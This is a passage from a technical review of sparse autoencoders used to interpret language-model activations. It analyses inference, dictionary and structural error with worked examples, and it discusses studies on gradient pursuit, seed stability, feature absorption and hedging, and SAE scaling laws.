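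A solver's result therefore gives a lower limit on inference error. An upper limit requires proof that no k-sparse code can leave a residual smaller than some given value. Without that proof, the best possible residual could be zero, and the encoder's entire residual could be inference error.

For the penalised problem, a good proof of this kind takes little compute. If a vector ν has an overlap of at most λ with every atom, then ν·x − ‖ν‖²/4 is a lower limit on the penalised total for every nonnegative code. Doubling the current residual and scaling it down until it meets this condition gives a usable ν. The difference between the current total and the lower limit is the duality gap. With (4, 0, 3), the slanted atom and λ = 0.4, two ISTA steps with α = 1/2 reach a total of 2.47, and the lower limit is 1.46. This proves that the total is within about 1.0 of the minimum, which is 2.15. The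 gap shrinks to zero as the solver converges.

But the duality gap measures error on the penalised problem, not the k-sparse one. A lower bound on the squared residual of k-sparse codes is the penalised minimum minus λ times the total weight of the best k-sparse code, and that weight is usually unknown. In the example, the exact code on the slanted atom and the axis has a total weight of 5.5, so the bound is 2.15 − 2.2 = −0.05. This is uninformative because a squared residual can't be negative.

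Branch and bound searches for the best k-sparse code directly. It divides the possible supports into groups by requiring some atoms and excluding others. For each group it computes a lower bound on the residual, and it discards the group if a code it has already found has a smaller residual. If the search finishes, the best code found is optimal. If it stops early, the lowest bound among the remaining groups is still a lower bound on the best residual. With 4,096 atoms and k = 32 there are about 10⁸⁰ supports, so the search is practical only if it discards large groups early. This is hard with an SAE dictionary because the undecided atoms usually span the whole space. They can then rebuild x exactly, which makes the bound zero unless one also caps the size of the weights or their total.

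Exact recovery conditions avoid the search by guaranteeing in advance that a solver will succeed. The classic condition uses the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest overlap between two different atoms. If x has an exact code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms, orthogonal matching pursuit finds it, and no other code is as sparse. The dictionary with the slanted atom has μ = 0.8, so the guarantee covers only one active atom. With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, μ is at least 0.041 for any choice of atoms, so the guarantee covers at most 12 active atoms, while SAEs commonly use several times that many.

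Costa and colleagues cite a looser condition: matching pursuit can find the right atoms even in a highly coherent dictionary if the strong overlaps stay within small groups. Exact recovery also requires an exact sparse code, which real activations do not have. Teams can compare several solvers and test them on made-up activations with known codes. These tests show how often a solver fails on the made-up activations, but they don't guarantee anything about the residual on a real one.

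### Swapping the encoder on a trained dictionary

Shrinkage is an obvious possible explanation when a solver beats an encoder. In the earlier example, a penalty with λ = 1 halved a feature of strength 1. With perpendicular atoms, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from every active weight, so a feature of strength 4 comes out at 3.5 and one of strength 0.4 disappears. Multiplying all the weights by one factor can't undo this, because weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. A refit restores the strengths of the remaining features but not the feature that disappeared, which is a support error.

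In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind ran an early test of both kinds of error in language models. They kept the dictionaries from ReLU SAEs trained on a one-layer model but computed the codes with gradient pursuit instead of the encoders. They measured loss recovered, which is how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation, compared with deleting the activation. At the same L0, gradient pursuit recovered significantly more than the encoders did. It did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, which shows that a strong solver could not make up for poor atoms.

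In one control, the team learned a rescaling of the encoder's weights to undo shrinkage. In another, they kept the encoder's k largest atoms and optimised the weights afresh for each activation. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both. Since refitting the weights removes weight error, the remaining advantage, at least in loss recovered, must come from choosing different atoms. The team plausibly suggested that overlap makes an encoder activate many atoms slightly, and these count towards L0 while contributing little. Gradient pursuit usually gives a substantial weight to any atom it selects.

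Later that year, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried gradient pursuit on much larger SAEs. They used dictionaries with an L0 near 60 from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, taken from Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. They gave each activation exactly as many atoms as the encoder had used for it. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent.

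Engels and colleagues do not specify whether the 3 to 5 percent fall in FVU is relative or in percentage points. Elsewhere they write "absolute" when they mean points, so they more likely mean a relative fall here. Starting from an FVU of 0.35, a relative fall of 3 to 5 percent gives 0.33 to 0.34, while a fall of 3 to 5 points gives 0.30 to 0.32 and removes 9 to 14 percent of the error. In either case, gradient pursuit left most of the error, including almost all of the part that a linear map from x cannot predict.

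Their explanation is that the solver mostly removed easy errors such as shrinkage. They report that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but this is weak evidence of shrinkage. Even with the best possible weights, a reconstruction is shorter than the activation x unless it is exact, because it is the closest point to x that the chosen atoms can reach. The best weights would leave the reconstruction 10 percent short if the chosen atoms could not reproduce 19 percent of x's squared length. A better test for shrinkage is whether scaling the reconstruction up reduces the residual.

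The 3 to 5 percent also understates inference error because the solver had to use the same number of active latents as the encoder on each activation. For a JumpReLU SAE, the best codes only need to match the encoder's average number across activations.

More recent measurements are larger. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that orthogonal matching pursuit reduces the length of the residual, relative to the length of x, by 15 to 25 percent. Inference error is defined in terms of the squared residual, which therefore falls by roughly 28 to 44 percent. The paper used dictionaries specially designed to save parameters, on 512-dimensional activations, so the result may not carry over to ordinary SAEs.

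*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) compares ordinary encoders with inference that is partly or wholly per-sample. Relying less on the encoder significantly reduced several known faults of SAEs, including atoms that never activate and feature absorption, in which the atom for a general feature stays inactive because a more specific atom activates in its place. According to a third-party summary of the paper, a few ISTA steps starting from the encoder's code cut the normalised reconstruction error of a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma by 31 percent, from 0.341 to 0.236. The dictionary stayed the same, and the experimenters tuned λ to match how often atoms were active.

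Another result in that summary is harder to use. For a TopK SAE on Pythia, a family of small open models, the error dropped from 1.499 to 0.087. An error above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than one that ignores the input, so the encoder was not working properly. The drop shows that a solver can make up for a broken encoder, but it doesn't measure the inference error of a working one.

The error also depends on how many steps the solver runs. For BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the highest scores across a batch instead of within each activation, the same summary lists an error of 0.477 after 5 ISTA steps and 0.046 after 50. If the number of active atoms stayed the same, anyone who stopped at 5 steps would have mistaken inference error for dictionary error.

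At face value, these results put inference error between a few percent and nearly half of the residual. They come from different models, dictionaries, solvers and ways of matching sparsity, so the range is not a confidence interval for any particular SAE. The Gemma results of 3 to 5 percent and 31 percent disagree most sharply. Matching the average count instead of each activation's count would explain some of the difference, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

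### Comparisons that also change the dictionary

Training a new SAE with a better encoder also changes the dictionary, so it does not measure inference error. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small using 406 million tokens of web text. The first was a ReLU SAE. The second replaced the SAE's encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that had one hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third was sparse coding, with 100 solver steps for each batch. Each method learned its own dictionary of 16,896 atoms.

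| Method | Normalised error | L0 | Atoms never active |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | none |

The MLP has lower error than the SAE and uses fewer atoms, so it is better overall. But the 0.006 difference in error could come from better codes, better atoms, or a large gain in one and a small loss in the other. Sparse coding has the highest error, but its L0 is about half the SAE's, so it can't be ranked against either method without a result at matching L0. Its L0 is also approximate, because the solver left no weight at exactly zero and the count includes only weights of at least 0.00001. Coding all three dictionaries with one solver at one L0 would give a fairer comparison of the atoms.

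Matching pursuit SAEs, which use matching pursuit as the encoder both during and after training, have the same problem. Costa and colleagues tested them on images of handwritten digits with k = 10. The matching pursuit SAEs' reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of standard SAEs levelled off. Their atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary than in standard SAEs, but the atoms selected for any single image overlapped less. The dictionary can contain similar atoms because matching pursuit subtracts what it has already reconstructed and so rarely uses them together. A one-pass encoder tends to activate similar atoms at the same time, which creates pressure during training to spread them apart.

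David Chanin trained matching pursuit SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), using 32,000 atoms and 300 million tokens. At L0 values of 85 and 265, they explained more variance than standard SAEs. But they had more feature absorption and did worse at sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from one or a few atoms. This was surprising because Costa, Fel and colleagues had proposed the design in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) partly to handle hierarchies of general and specific features. Each round of matching pursuit also takes as much computation as a full pass through a normal encoder, and training took about 24 hours, compared with 2 for a standard SAE.

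The absorption results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that per-sample inference reduces absorption. According to the summary of their paper, they refined codes on an unchanged dictionary, whereas Chanin's solver shaped the dictionary throughout training. Absorption lets a code use one specific atom where it would otherwise need two, and a stronger solver may simply help the dictionary learn such atoms.

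### The case for a simple encoder

One argument for weak encoders is that the network may be unable to use a feature that only an elaborate solver can find. Anthropic's interpretability team had this concern when it applied SAEs to language models in 2023. A layer reads activations with a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, and an iterative solver inside it seems implausible. A dictionary trained with a solver might therefore reconstruct activations very well from directions that the network doesn't use in its computation.

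O'Neill and colleagues call this restriction excessive. They argue that an encoder should match the complexity of the network that produces the activations, which uses many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. This reply is incomplete because it describes how the network writes features, whereas the original concern was about how later layers read them. A stronger reply would be that the later layers also form a deep network and could separate overlapping features over several steps. However, an encoder has to read all the features accurately at once, while a neuron may need to read only one.

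The Google DeepMind team partly addressed this concern. In their experiments, an SAE with a simple encoder learned the atoms, and the solver only assigned weights to them afterwards. The solver therefore cannot add new directions. The concern still applies to the codes, because the solver can assign an existing atom to an activation in which the network does not use that feature.

Evidence on the quality of the features themselves is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model explain 500 features per method from the tokens that activated each feature most, then tested whether each explanation predicted the feature's activity on other text. The median score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the MLP. This counts against the prediction that stronger encoders find less natural features. They cannot yet explain the MLP's advantage, and they note that explanations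 based on the strongest activations can miss what a feature does at lower strengths. Chanin's probing results, however, favour the simple encoder.

BeFOND, the method of Vafaii and colleagues, has no encoder and updates each code over ten steps. With 524,288 atoms on Gemma 2 2B, it reached 78.9 percent accuracy in probing with a single atom, while the best one-pass SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens reached 77.4 percent. Another iterative method in the same comparison reached 75.1 percent, which shows that iterating is not enough to produce better features. BeFOND also updates its dictionary by a different rule, so we cannot attribute its lead to inference alone.

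For a fixed dictionary, the encoder and gradient pursuit disagree mainly on weak activations. When the Google DeepMind team plotted one feature's weights from the two methods against each other, the weights agreed closely where the feature was strong and were barely correlated where it was weak. The team could not tell whether the weak activations were noise or real features that the two methods detect differently. If they are mostly noise, removing some of the measured inference error would improve reconstruction without improving our understanding of the network.

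## Dictionary error: missing, misdirected and merged atoms

Dictionary error is a single number, so it doesn't identify which atoms are at fault or what is wrong with them.

Take a feature whose direction is f₁, a vector of length one. A dictionary can get it wrong in four ways:

- Missing: no atom points anywhere near f₁.
- Misdirected: the nearest atom points slightly away from f₁.
- Merged: a single atom mixes f₁ with another feature, f₂.
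- Split: several atoms represent f₁, each on a different subset of the inputs.

A misdirected atom captures only part of its feature's energy (its squared strength). Suppose the atom has cosine c with f₁ and the activation is f₁ at strength t. The best weight is ct, which leaves a squared residual of t²(1 − c²). The atom therefore misses 19 percent of the energy at a cosine of 0.9 and 51 percent at 0.7, a common threshold for calling two atoms a match. A solver can recover some of the missed energy by activating another atom, so a misdirected atom increases either the residual or the number of active atoms.

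The table compares the four faults in a dictionary of two atoms with k = 1. The features f₁, f₂ and f₃ are perpendicular, and the misdirected atom is tilted away from f₁ in a direction unrelated to f₂. The last three columns give the squared residual of the best code for each activation.

| Fault | Atoms | f₁ | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | f₁ and f₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f₂ missing | f₁ and f₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
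| f₁ misdirected | one at cosine 0.9 to f₁, and f₂ | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| f₁ and f₂ merged | one halfway between them, and f₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f₁ split | f₁ twice | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting f₁ does not worsen the reconstruction of f₁, but it leaves f₂ without an atom, so the residuals are the same as when f₂ is missing. Merging increases the error when the features occur separately and removes it when they occur together. If f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂ are the only activations, the merged atom beats the correct pair whenever f₁ + f₂ occurs more than half as often as the other two combined.

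### When the data determine the dictionary

Even a perfect learning algorithm can find the true atoms only if no other dictionary fits the data equally well, ignoring differences in the order and signs of the atoms. The true dictionary is then called identifiable. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes conditions for identifiability worked out by Hillar and Sommer, Gribonval and co-authors, and several other groups. These groups assume that a sparse dictionary generated the data.

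For example, with k = 2 and no noise, all activations that contain features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and all those that contain features 1 and 3 lie in another. The planes meet in a line in the direction of feature 1. With enough different pairs, the data determine every atom in this way.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves a version of this result for SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same distribution have nearly the same atoms and codes if the following conditions hold:

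- Each atom is sometimes the only one that two activations share, and any two atoms sometimes occur in activations that share none.
- The weights on each support vary enough to fill the space that its atoms span.
- The atoms of any two supports that occur in the data are, taken together, close to perpendicular.
- Both SAEs leave little error on almost every activation.

The condition on angles keeps the codes unique. It serves the same purpose as the earlier requirement that no set of 2k or fewer atoms be linearly dependent, which *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) also assumes. When atoms are nearly perpendicular, such sets are far from linearly dependent, so a small error in the activation causes only a small error in the code.

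The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error goes to zero, and real SAEs have a lot of reconstruction error. Language data probably also violate the condition on shared atoms. If a "Labrador" feature occurs only when a "dog" feature does, any two activations that share "Labrador" also share "dog". Their common part is a plane, so the data determine the Labrador direction only up to an added multiple of the dog direction.

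Identifying the dictionary also takes enough data. For normally distributed weights, *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower limit on the number of samples that grows with the square of the number of atoms and with the amount of noise. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 atoms would raise this limit sixteenfold.

### Training the same SAE twice

Because a language model's true dictionary is unknown, one way to check a learned dictionary is to train a second SAE and compare the two. If there is one true dictionary, repeated runs must agree when training reliably finds it, and at least one run is wrong when two disagree.

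Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the atoms one to one to maximise the average similarity. An atom counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their atoms. Over nine runs, about 35 percent of the atoms in a run matched nothing in the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms, two runs shared only 30 percent.

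The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or k increased, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs isn't independent evidence.

An unmatched atom may represent a feature that the other run missed, or the other run may cover the same region with atoms that point in different directions. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms and k = 64 on layer 7 of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). About 52 percent of atoms reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent.

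The unstable atoms occupied a lower-dimensional region than the stable ones. This region was reproducible, because the main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms also approximated another run's unstable atoms well. A synthetic test in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane, produced the same pattern. SAEs found the 80 features almost every time, but an atom for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

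This looks like misdirection within the right subspace, and it may add little to the residual. If enough atoms are spread around a plane, two of them can reconstruct any activation in it, so each feature needs at most one extra active atom. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable atoms from the GPT-2 SAEs did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable atoms to allow for their lower activity. They caution that this mechanism may not account for every unstable atom. With more training, the unstable share fell to about 8 percent at 10 billion tokens and then levelled off.

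The average atom in the GPT-2 study reappeared in 75 percent of runs, compared with the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found. Paulo and Belrose used wider SAEs, trained on a different model and a different kind of layer, and their matching rule also required the encoder vectors to agree. The two figures therefore don't estimate the same quantity.

Missing atoms can also make runs disagree. One experiment in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* used data built from 4,096 atoms whose weights could be positive or negative. Matched atoms from two TopK runs had an average cosine of only 0.61. TopK keeps mostly positive weights, so it needs a separate atom for each sign, but the SAEs had only half the atoms this requires. Allowing negative weights raised the average cosine to 0.94. With a five-step encoder and a training term that pushed co-occurring atoms apart, it reached 0.999.

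Better reconstruction does not necessarily come with better agreement between runs. On real activations from Pythia 160M, the version with the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four SAEs tested (0.148, compared with 0.166 for TopK), but its runs agreed least, with an average cosine of 0.80. In the GPT-2 study, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 had a smaller share of unstable atoms than TopK at 64 (0.3 versus 9.8 percent) but explained less of the variance (83 versus 89 percent).

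Agreement between runs is not sufficient evidence that a dictionary is correct. Principal component analysis gives the same answer every time, but its components are not necessarily the features a network uses. Runs that agree on atoms can also disagree on codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders to choose different supports. For TopK on Pythia, matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but for a typical activation only 40 percent of the atoms active in either run were active in both.

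Seed tests remain useful because they can catch errors that other checks miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few atoms were stable across seeds, but automatically generated explanations of those atoms could still get high scores.

### Training objectives that favour the wrong atoms

Runs can agree on the wrong atoms because the wrong atoms sometimes minimise the training loss. Suppose f₁ is "dog" and f₂ is "Labrador", and they are perpendicular and each have strength 1. With one atom for each, the activation f₁ + f₂ needs two active atoms with a total weight of 2. The halfway atom from the table above rebuilds it alone, with a weight of 1.41. Replacing the Labrador atom with that atom still leaves no residual, and it lowers a penalty on total weight or on the number of active atoms.

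This is feature absorption. The Labrador atom is now a merged atom, and the dog feature is split between that atom and the dog atom, which no longer activates on Labradors. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of an atom for cities in the United States that does not activate on New York or Detroit because each has its own atom.

If the dictionary has room for only one atom, the same pair of features causes a different fault, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. They computed the loss for a single atom when f₁ occurs alone with probability 0.3 and together with f₂ with probability 0.1. The loss had one minimum, with the atom between f₁ and f₁ + f₂, and adding a sparsity penalty did not move that minimum.

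Without offsets or a penalty, an atom along f₁ leaves a mean squared residual of 0.1, because it loses f₂ completely. The best atom mixes the two features, with a cosine of 0.96 with f₁ and 0.29 with f₂, and leaves a residual of 0.070. With n = 1 and k = 1, the correct atom has a dictionary error of 0.030, while the mixed atom has none. The best atom is unique apart from its sign, so every run that reaches the minimum would find the same wrong atom, and a seed test would not detect the error.

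Hedging requires only that two features be correlated, whereas absorption requires one to imply the other. If two features tend not to occur together, the atom for one includes a negative amount of the other. When Chanin and colleagues made the features independent, the SAE's atom was correct, but the decoder's offset b still included the missing feature, f₂, at a strength of 0.2, equal to the probability that f₂ was active.

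Hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries because more features lack an atom, while absorption gets worse in wider ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, reduce absorption. But the innermost parts are effectively very narrow SAEs, which makes hedging worse.

Setting L0 too low causes similar mixing even when there are enough atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five perpendicular features, two of them active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct atoms but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. During training, the atoms for the other four features each picked up some of the first. They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low, so a better optimiser would not help and might reach the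 wrong atoms sooner. If L0 is too high, some atoms also mix features, but many stay correct.

The training objective can also cause splitting. Mencattini and colleagues describe SAEs trained on image models in which several atoms share one concept, so an atom's activation map has holes inside the object. The usual loss treats each image patch separately and ignores how the patches are arranged, so it does not favour covering an object with one atom over scattering it across several. They added a term that favours similar codes in neighbouring patches, and a separate component for local detail. This improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On real image activations, it made the atoms match concepts better but increased the reconstruction error.

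### Training a wider dictionary

A wider dictionary usually leaves a smaller residual, but this does not prove that the narrower one lacked a feature. Suppose one activation has residual r, and we add an atom in the direction of r with a small weight t. The squared residual falls by about 2‖r‖t, while the sparsity penalty rises by λt. The atom therefore lowers that activation's loss whenever ‖r‖ is more than λ/2, whether or not r corresponds to a feature. Dorrell derives this condition and shows that a sufficiently wide dictionary can always reach the lowest loss with at most one active atom per activation. This explains why SAEs keep splitting features as they get wider, for example from "maths" into "geometry" and "topology".

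Widening the dictionary also lowers E*, so the drop in the residual does not measure the dictionary error at the original size. Whether some error remains at every width is a question about structural error.

How the old atoms change when new ones are added is more informative. If an atom contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own atom should remove that part from the old one. Chanin and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with SAEs of 128 to 65,536 atoms. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 atoms, and trained it on another 250 million. As a control, they continued training the original SAE on the same tokens without adding atoms. They measured how much of the difference between the old atoms in the expanded SAE and those in the control lay in the space spanned by the new atoms, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

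The measure was much higher at 4,096 atoms or fewer, and it was above zero for every SAE. This is good evidence that hedging worsens as dictionaries get narrower. The small positive values at large widths are harder to interpret because the random directions are a weak baseline. Atoms may drift more in directions where activations vary a lot, and the new atoms probably point in such directions, so some of the measured movement could be ordinary drift.

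Chanin and Garriga-Alonso check L0 using the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of atoms, since atoms that mix the same features overlap more. In a toy model with perpendicular features, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 atoms trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also worked best near 200, while many openly released SAEs have an L0 below 100. But one of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The measure also requires training a series of SAEs, and it doesn't show which atoms in a given SAE are mixed.

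### Learning the dictionary with another algorithm

If the SAE training method is responsible for bad atoms, a different method might find better ones. K-SVD is a classic algorithm that alternates between computing codes and updating atoms. To update an atom, it takes the residuals of all the activations that use the atom, adds the atom's contribution back, and points the atom in the direction that captures the most of their squared length. K-SVD has no trained encoder, so the atoms cannot adapt to an encoder's weaknesses, although they can adapt to the weaknesses of the solver that computes the codes.

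The original K-SVD algorithm is too slow for language models. Valentin and colleagues developed DB-KSVD, which computes codes with matching pursuit and updates atoms in parallel batches. With 2.6 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 atoms and k = 20, DB-KSVD took about 8 minutes, while their baseline version of K-SVD would have taken an estimated 30 days or more. On six benchmark metrics, DB-KSVD beat ReLU SAEs in almost every case and roughly matched newer SAEs, except in how well a language model could explain its atoms.

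They also compared the two methods on activations from DINOv2-B, an image model, with 4,096 atoms and k = 32. DB-KSVD explained 81.7 percent of the variance and the SAE 79.4 percent, so DB-KSVD's FVU was about 11 percent lower. The SAE did better at single-atom probing, reaching 93.2 percent accuracy compared with 89.3 percent for DB-KSVD.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two different methods may reach similar scores because both are near the theoretical limit. If so, SAEs would have little dictionary error. The evidence for this is weak because DB-KSVD also changes how the codes are computed, so better codes could make up for worse atoms. Its dictionary also contains many pairs of almost identical atoms. Replacing one atom in each pair with a more useful one should lower the residual, so DB-KSVD's dictionary probably isn't close to optimal.

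*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary from the model's own activations instead of learning atoms by gradient descent. The method codes each new activation with matching pursuit and adds that activation to the dictionary as an atom if the squared residual exceeds a threshold. This needs about 1 percent of the data and training time of an SAE.

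Leask and colleagues measured how well the language model predicted text when the reconstructions replaced its activations. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally beat ReLU SAEs but did worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B it did much worse than SAEs. If matching pursuit computes codes at least as well as an SAE encoder, the shortfall on Gemma must come from the atoms. This is plausible because an atom copied from an activation merges all the features present at that token. ITDA's lead over ReLU SAEs on Pythia, however, could come from better atoms or better codes.

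### Testing whether the atoms could be optimal

Dorrell's optimality conditions test a trained dictionary without training another. They apply when the weights are nonnegative and the dictionary and codes together minimise squared error plus a penalty on total weight. At such a minimum, no small change to the atoms and codes can lower the loss, so there are limits on how any two atoms can be related.

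For atoms 1 and 2, let c be the cosine between them and m₂ the average weight of atom 2 over all activations. If atom 2 is sometimes off, the condition becomes

lowest z₂/m₂ ≤ 1 − c ≤ highest z₂/m₂, over the activations where atom 1 is off

The condition must also hold with the two atoms swapped. Suppose atom 1 is "dog" and atom 2 is "Labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "Labrador" is off too, so z₂ is zero and the condition requires c = 1. The atoms would have to be identical, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain separate atoms for a general feature and a special case of it. Absorption removes this conflict. If the Labrador atom is active at strength 1 on a tenth of activations and the dog atom is off for all of them, z₂/m₂ ranges from 0 to 10, and any angle between the atoms is allowed.

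Similar conditions limit what an optimal dictionary can leave in the residual. If "dog" has an atom and "Labrador" does not, the dog atom must take on part of the Labrador direction, even when the two directions are perpendicular. Hedging therefore also follows from the optimality conditions. A missing feature can stay in the residual if it varies widely while each atom is off. A stronger sparsity penalty loosens these limits.

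Dorrell tested the conditions on a ReLU SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active atoms, none of the 14 million pairs violated the pairwise condition on web text like the SAE's training data. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On French text, for example, whenever an atom for words such as "as" or "like" was active, an atom for French loan words was active too. The clearest violations of the residual conditions also came from code, where atoms that had tracked formatting in web text responded to whitespace.

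An optimal dictionary must pass these tests, but a suboptimal one can pass too, so the result on web text rules out only some kinds of optimisation failure. A dictionary with separate atoms for "dog" and "Labrador" would fail the tests and one with absorption would pass, so passing is not evidence that the atoms match the network's features. The violations on other data show that the SAE is not optimal there, but they don't establish that the dictionary is the cause, because the SAE's own encoder produced the codes and may also work less well on unfamiliar text.

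## Structural error: dense, curved and dominant components of activations

Researchers cannot read structural error off a trained SAE, because the SAE's residual also contains inference and dictionary error. They look for it indirectly, by measuring how the residual changes as the number of atoms n and the number of active atoms k grow. Four kinds of structure could make it shrink slowly:

- Unstructured noise varies equally in all d dimensions.
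- A dense low-rank part varies within a small number of dimensions, m, on nearly every input.
- Curved features, such as the circle of weekdays, lie on a curve or surface instead of along one direction.
- Dominant components are one or two directions with far more variance than the rest.

| Component | Effect of more atoms | Effect of more active atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured noise | tiny | steady, with no residual once k reaches d |
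| Dense part in m dimensions | little, once 2m atoms span it | large, until k has m atoms to spare |
| Curved feature in m dimensions | steady, but slower for larger m | large, until the active atoms span the space the curve bends through |
| One dominant direction | none after two atoms | none after one active atom |

A dense part with m directions needs 2m atoms because, with nonnegative weights, each direction takes one atom per sign. That is a small fraction of most dictionaries, but the dense part uses a larger share of the k atoms active on each input. Each direction uses one of its two atoms at a time, so if m is 20 and k is 32, only 12 active atoms are left for everything else.

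An SAE may drop the dense part instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models an activation as one stable direction plus Gaussian variation spread over many others. If each part has an average squared length of 1 and the variation covers 100 perpendicular directions, the typical strength in any one of them is 0.1. A sparsity penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts 0.25 from every weight, so an atom for one of these directions is active on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. Even if the dictionary has a perfect atom for every direction, the SAE keeps the stable direction but loses nearly all the variation, which is half of the total squared length.

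### The scaling law and its floor

To see how the residual depends on n and k in practice, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations until they converged, and fitted one formula to their FVU:

L(n,k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, at a rate set by α(k). The second term, B(k), is the irreducible loss, which does not depend on n. The fitted coefficients give A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k), α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k and B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k). The table evaluates the formula at three values of k.

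| k | α(k) | Floor B(k) | FVU at 131,072 atoms | FVU at 16.8 million atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The last column is partly an extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-atom SAE to convergence.

Extra atoms help more when k is larger, but raising k from 8 to 128 lowers the floor by only a fifth. This is evidence against a dense part of, say, 20 dimensions as the main cause, because 120 extra active atoms should have been more than enough to remove it.

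The formula holds only for small k, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. On GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the trends began to break down at k = 256 and clearly failed at 512. Many atoms in those SAEs were active on a large share of tokens, much like principal components.

Gao and colleagues had not expected an error floor, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but the formula fitted substantially better with one. They tentatively suggest that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that the least structured may be pure noise. As a control, they trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions. The error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small activations. At these rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many atoms for the GPT-2 small activations and about 34 million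 times as many for the random vectors.

### Why random vectors need so many atoms

The slow rate follows from a covering argument. For unit vectors in random directions, with one active atom allowed, an atom can reconstruct a vector with squared error at most ε only if the angle between them is small enough. Each atom therefore covers a cap on the unit sphere, and the dictionary needs enough atoms for their caps to cover the whole sphere.

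In three dimensions, with ε = 0.1, one cap covers 2.6 percent of the sphere, so a few dozen atoms are enough. But a cap's share of the sphere is roughly ε^((d−1)/2), which shrinks exponentially as d grows. In 768 dimensions, the same accuracy requires around 10³⁸⁰ atoms.

With k active atoms, each support covers the vectors near a k-dimensional subspace. A dictionary of n atoms has at most about nᵏ/k! supports, and each covers roughly a fraction ε^((d−k)/2) of the data to within an error of ε. The error therefore cannot fall faster than about n^(−2k/(d−k)), which is n^(−0.09) for d = 768 and k = 32. With the constants included, this argument proves that no dictionary of 32,768 atoms can bring the FVU below 0.42 on this Gaussian data with any solver. With a million atoms, the limit is 0.31.

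So a large part of the error in the Gaussian control is certainly structural, and most of it may well be. The SAEs improved even more slowly than the limit does, which means some of the error could also come from the dictionary or inference.

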